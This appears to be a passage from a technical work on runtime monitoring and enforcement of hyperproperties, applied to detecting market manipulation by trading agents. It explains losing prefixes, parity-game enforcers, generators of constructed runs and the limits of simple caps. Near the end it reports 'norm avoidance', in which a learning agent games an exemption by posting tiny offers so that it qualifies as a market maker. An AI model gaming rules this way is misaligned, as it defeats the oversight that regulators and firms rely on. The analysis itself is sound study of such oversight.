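Enforcing is harder than monitoring, because an enforcer must choose outputs that still allow it to comply later. Suppose a shop has to obey two rules. It must charge the same price on days with the same public demand, whatever its private costs, and it may never charge less than that day's cost, which varies between 7 and 12 dollars.

| Day | Public demand | Cost | Price |
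|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | High | $8 | $10 |
| Tuesday | High | $11 | Must equal $10 and be at least $11 |

Monday's price of $10 broke neither rule, but it left the shop with no lawful price on Tuesday. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) call a record like Monday's a losing prefix, after which no strategy can guarantee compliance. An enforcer that checked far enough ahead would have replaced the $10 with at least $12.

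Neufeld's supervisor does not look ahead in this way. In one of Neufeld's examples, a self-driving car follows a one-way street to a private road that it is not allowed to enter. By the time the supervisor intervenes, the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally.

Coenen and colleagues require an enforcer to guarantee compliance and to leave the program's output unchanged until the program is about to produce a losing prefix. They study two ways runs can arrive.

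When a known number of runs take place **side by side**, such as two copies of a pricing program serving two customers, the enforcer can rewrite the HyperLTL formula as an ordinary LTL formula about their combined record. The ownership rule for a fixed list of accounts expands into one formula per pair in much the same way.

The enforcer then turns the LTL formula into a parity game. Two players take turns moving around a graph of numbered positions, one choosing the program's outputs and the other its inputs. The first player wins if the highest number that keeps recurring is even, and the numbers are set so that winning means satisfying the formula. Before the program starts, the enforcer works out which positions the first player can always win from. It accepts the program's outputs as long as the game stays in those positions. If the next output would move the game out of them, the enforcer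 takes over and chooses outputs using the winning strategy.

Almost all the computation happens before the program starts. For pairs of runs of an algorithm that shares a resource between two processes, preparing the game took 313 seconds. The enforcer then processed 10,000 steps in about 0.15 seconds, even though it had to intervene. With more than two runs, the preparation did not finish within two hours.

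When runs arrive one after another, as trading days do, the enforcer cannot change a finished run and doesn't know how many more will come. Coenen and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no algorithm can take any HyperLTL formula whose only quantifiers are "for every" and decide whether a suitable enforcer exists. Such an algorithm would also decide whether any program can satisfy a given formula of this kind, and earlier researchers had proved that no algorithm can decide that.

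The problem becomes solvable with a much weaker guarantee, that the enforcer will finish the current run in a way that fits the earlier ones. In the shop, the enforcer would accept $10 on Monday, and the problem would show up only on Tuesday. The enforcer must also build a new game after every run, which soon takes a great deal of computation. It can reuse much of the previous game if the rules are restricted to safety properties, whose breaches always show up at a definite moment. Even with this restriction, the guarantee doesn't cover later runs.

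### Building the missing run

If a monitor cannot wait for a missing run, it can sometimes use a generator to build a set of candidate runs from the observed trace, as Chalupa and colleagues propose. The rule can then require that every observed run has a matching *constructed* run, which the monitor can check as soon as it has observed one run.

The accuracy of the verdict depends on the generator. For alarms to be reliable, the generator must over-approximate the system, meaning that its set includes every run that could really serve as a partner and may include runs that could never happen. If no run in this larger set matches, none in the true set does either, so an alarm raised for lack of a match is always correct.

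Suppose an auditor knows that the shop's program charges between 8 and 11 dollars when the secret bit is 1. The generator returns every sequence of prices in that range. If the program charges 12 when the bit is 0, the monitor correctly reports a breach. If it charges 9, the monitor finds a match among the generated sequences and reports nothing, even if the program never charges 9 when the bit is 1. The monitor can therefore miss breaches but doesn't raise false alarms.

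A generator must also be monotonic. As the observed run grows, the generator may extend the traces it has already constructed, but it may not discard or rewrite them.

Chalupa and colleagues tested the method on robots, shared queues and small programs. In one test, a robot crossed a grid to a secret target, following public instructions about which areas to visit. Its visible route was not supposed to depend on the target. A monitor that waited for two conflicting runs often needed hundreds of runs, and it found nothing when the instructions listed more than nine areas. A monitor whose generator sampled other runs with the same instructions usually found the leak after one or two runs. The replay test for RealPage's software has the same advantage, because the auditor chooses the second run and doesn't have to wait for two nights with the same public data.

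In another test, the rule required that for any two runs there be a third with the public behavior of the first and the secret inputs of the second. The test used 30 programs written in C or C++. On its own, the monitor treated 200 observed runs as the only possible ones, so it wrongly reported breaches in several programs. Adding a generator that searched the code for the missing run corrected these errors, though the search sometimes took longer than comparing the observed runs.

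These monitors could be too slow for a fast market. Checking 2,400 operations on a shared queue took 25 seconds, and checking 3,200 exceeded the 30-second limit. The generator in that test used brute-force search, and a better one might be much faster. In a second robot experiment, a generator that returned one well-chosen run was far faster than one that returned every candidate.

### A wheat trader with a constructed price

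None of these tests involved a market, but an invented example shows how the method could apply to one. An agent buys wheat futures on exchange A. Exchange B lists a similar contract, which the agent does not trade. The generator assumes that without the agent's orders, the price on A would be between 5 and 15 cents above the price on B. It returns every sequence of prices in that range. The rule allows a tolerance of 3 cents:

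∀π. ∃π′ ∈ without(π). G (|price(π) − price(π′)| ≤ 0.03)

Here π is an observed run, and "without" is the generator.

| Time | Contracts bought so far | Price on B | Constructed range for A | Actual price on A | Distance outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | $6.00 | $6.05–6.15 | $6.10 | 0 |
| 10:01 | 200 | $6.01 | $6.06–6.16 | $6.15 | 0 |
| 10:02 | 500 | $6.01 | $6.06–6.16 | $6.18 | 2 cents |
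| 10:03 | 900 | $6.02 | $6.07–6.17 | $6.22 | 5 cents |

The monitor raises an alarm at 10:03. If the generator's assumption is right, the agent's orders had raised the price by at least 5 cents and possibly 15. The lack of an alarm at 10:01 is less informative, because the price without the orders could have been $6.06, 9 cents below the actual price.

**A wrong market model can cause a false alarm.** Suppose a flood has delayed wheat deliveries near exchange A, and the price there would have been $6.21 at 10:03 without the agent. The agent added only 1 cent, so the alarm is false. The constructed range left out the true alternative, so the generator did not over-approximate the market.

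The model can also be wrong in the agent's favor. When the agent makes wheat expensive on A, other traders may buy it on B instead. Suppose their buying had raised the price on B by 4 cents by 10:02. Without the agent, the price on B would have been $5.97 and the range for A would have been $6.02 to $6.12. The actual price on A was 6 cents above that range, but the monitor measured a gap of 2 cents and raised no alarm.

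A wider range makes false alarms less likely and missed breaches more likely. In the example based on the Wilson case, a generator that allowed for both baselines would return a range from 3.00 to 3.25 percent. The settlement price of 3.10 percent falls within that range, so the monitor would raise no alarm and would not resolve the question that the court had to decide.

Suppose an analyst later studies the full day's data and concludes that the normal gap that day was 15 to 25 cents. The range at 10:03 becomes $6.17 to $6.27, and the alarm disappears. By then an enforcer might have blocked the agent's orders for hours. The new estimate violates the requirement that generators be monotonic, because it discards constructed prices such as $6.10.

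Widening the gap to between 5 and 25 cents would satisfy that requirement, since every earlier constructed trace would remain. But it would still cancel the alarm, because one of the added traces would match the actual price. Alarms are therefore final only if the generator never adds alternatives for past moments. The simplest way to ensure this is to fix the model before trading starts. The analyst can still use the later estimate as evidence in an investigation.

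An enforcer also cannot guarantee that the price stays in the range, because other traders can push it out even if the agent does nothing. In Coenen's terms, the enforcer would be in a losing position from the start. It could instead enforce a rule about the agent's own conduct, such as "never buy while the price is more than 3 cents above the range".

### Logging the baseline as another variable

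An engineer might object that none of this requires constructed traces. The firm could calculate the top of the range each minute, record it in the log as "high", and check an ordinary LTL formula:

G (price ≤ high + 0.03)

The objection is correct about the formula. With the numbers above, this formula raises the same alarm at 10:03. Neufeld's supervisor could use the comparison too, as a label that forbids buying when the price is too high. The formula for the Wilson case worked the same way, with the baseline already in the log.

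But calculating "high" still requires comparing the market with a run that never happened. Two logs can contain the same orders and prices but different values of "high", and the monitor will then clear one and flag the other. An investigator has to examine how the firm calculated the variable to find out which verdict is right. A firm that supplied its own values could make almost any trade comply.

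Any rule could be treated this way. If somebody correctly set a variable called "lawful" at every step, the whole law on market manipulation could be written as the LTL formula G lawful, but the formula wouldn't help anyone decide what is lawful.

Some added variables, such as the probabilities that a seller logs for the regret audit, avoid this problem because they record how the seller's program ran. The variable "high" has the problem because its value is already the answer to a counterfactual question.

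The generator's main advantage is that it makes the comparison part of the specification, so an outside expert can ask whether the range includes every plausible price and whether later data can change it. A firm can still store the results in its log if it also records the model and data that produced them.

### Simpler rules as substitutes

A regulator might prefer to avoid baselines and instead cap a quantity recorded in the agent's own log, such as the agent's estimated effect on the price.

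Suppose a generator assumes that every 100 contracts the agent buys raise the price by at least half a cent. It subtracts the total assumed increase from the actual price to get the top of the constructed range. The actual price then cancels out when the monitor compares it with this range. With a tolerance of 3 cents, the counterfactual rule becomes a position limit, because the monitor raises an alarm whenever the agent's net purchases exceed 600 contracts, whatever happens in the market.

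An enforcer can easily apply such a cap, and the agent always knows how much more it may buy. But the cap would block an honest fund that needed 900 contracts on a busy day, even if its orders barely moved the price. It would also miss most of DRW's bids in the Wilson case, because sellers rarely accepted them. Two accounts could evade the cap by buying 500 contracts each, unless the enforcer saw their joint trace.

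A second option is to cap the ratio of orders to trades, but the figures from Coscia's trial suggest this is not a good way to catch spoofers. In the copper example, assuming one order at each price, his programs placed seven orders and two filled, a ratio of 3.5. At his average fill rates, the same mix of orders would give a ratio of about 10. If high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, as Coscia said, their ratio is about 50. A cap of 20 would then have stopped many of them and let Coscia continue.

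The ratio is also a poor test for other kinds of manipulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues' program could push up prices without canceling any orders, so its ratio could be as low as 1. A similar ratio also sometimes flagged Nandi and colleagues' honest market maker.

Exempting market makers would reduce these false alarms, but it would give a learning agent a reason to qualify for the exemption. The agent might post tiny offers to buy and sell just to count as a market maker. Alcaraz studies this kind of behavior as "norm avoidance", where an agent games a rule, for instance by reaching a state where an exception applies.

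Caps still limit the damage that a faulty or manipulative agent can do in a few seconds. Someone who hits a cap by mistake usually loses only time, because a person at the firm can review the order and release it. An accusation of manipulation is much more serious, so a firm would be wise to let the enforcer apply caps automatically but have a person review any alarm that depends on a constructed price.
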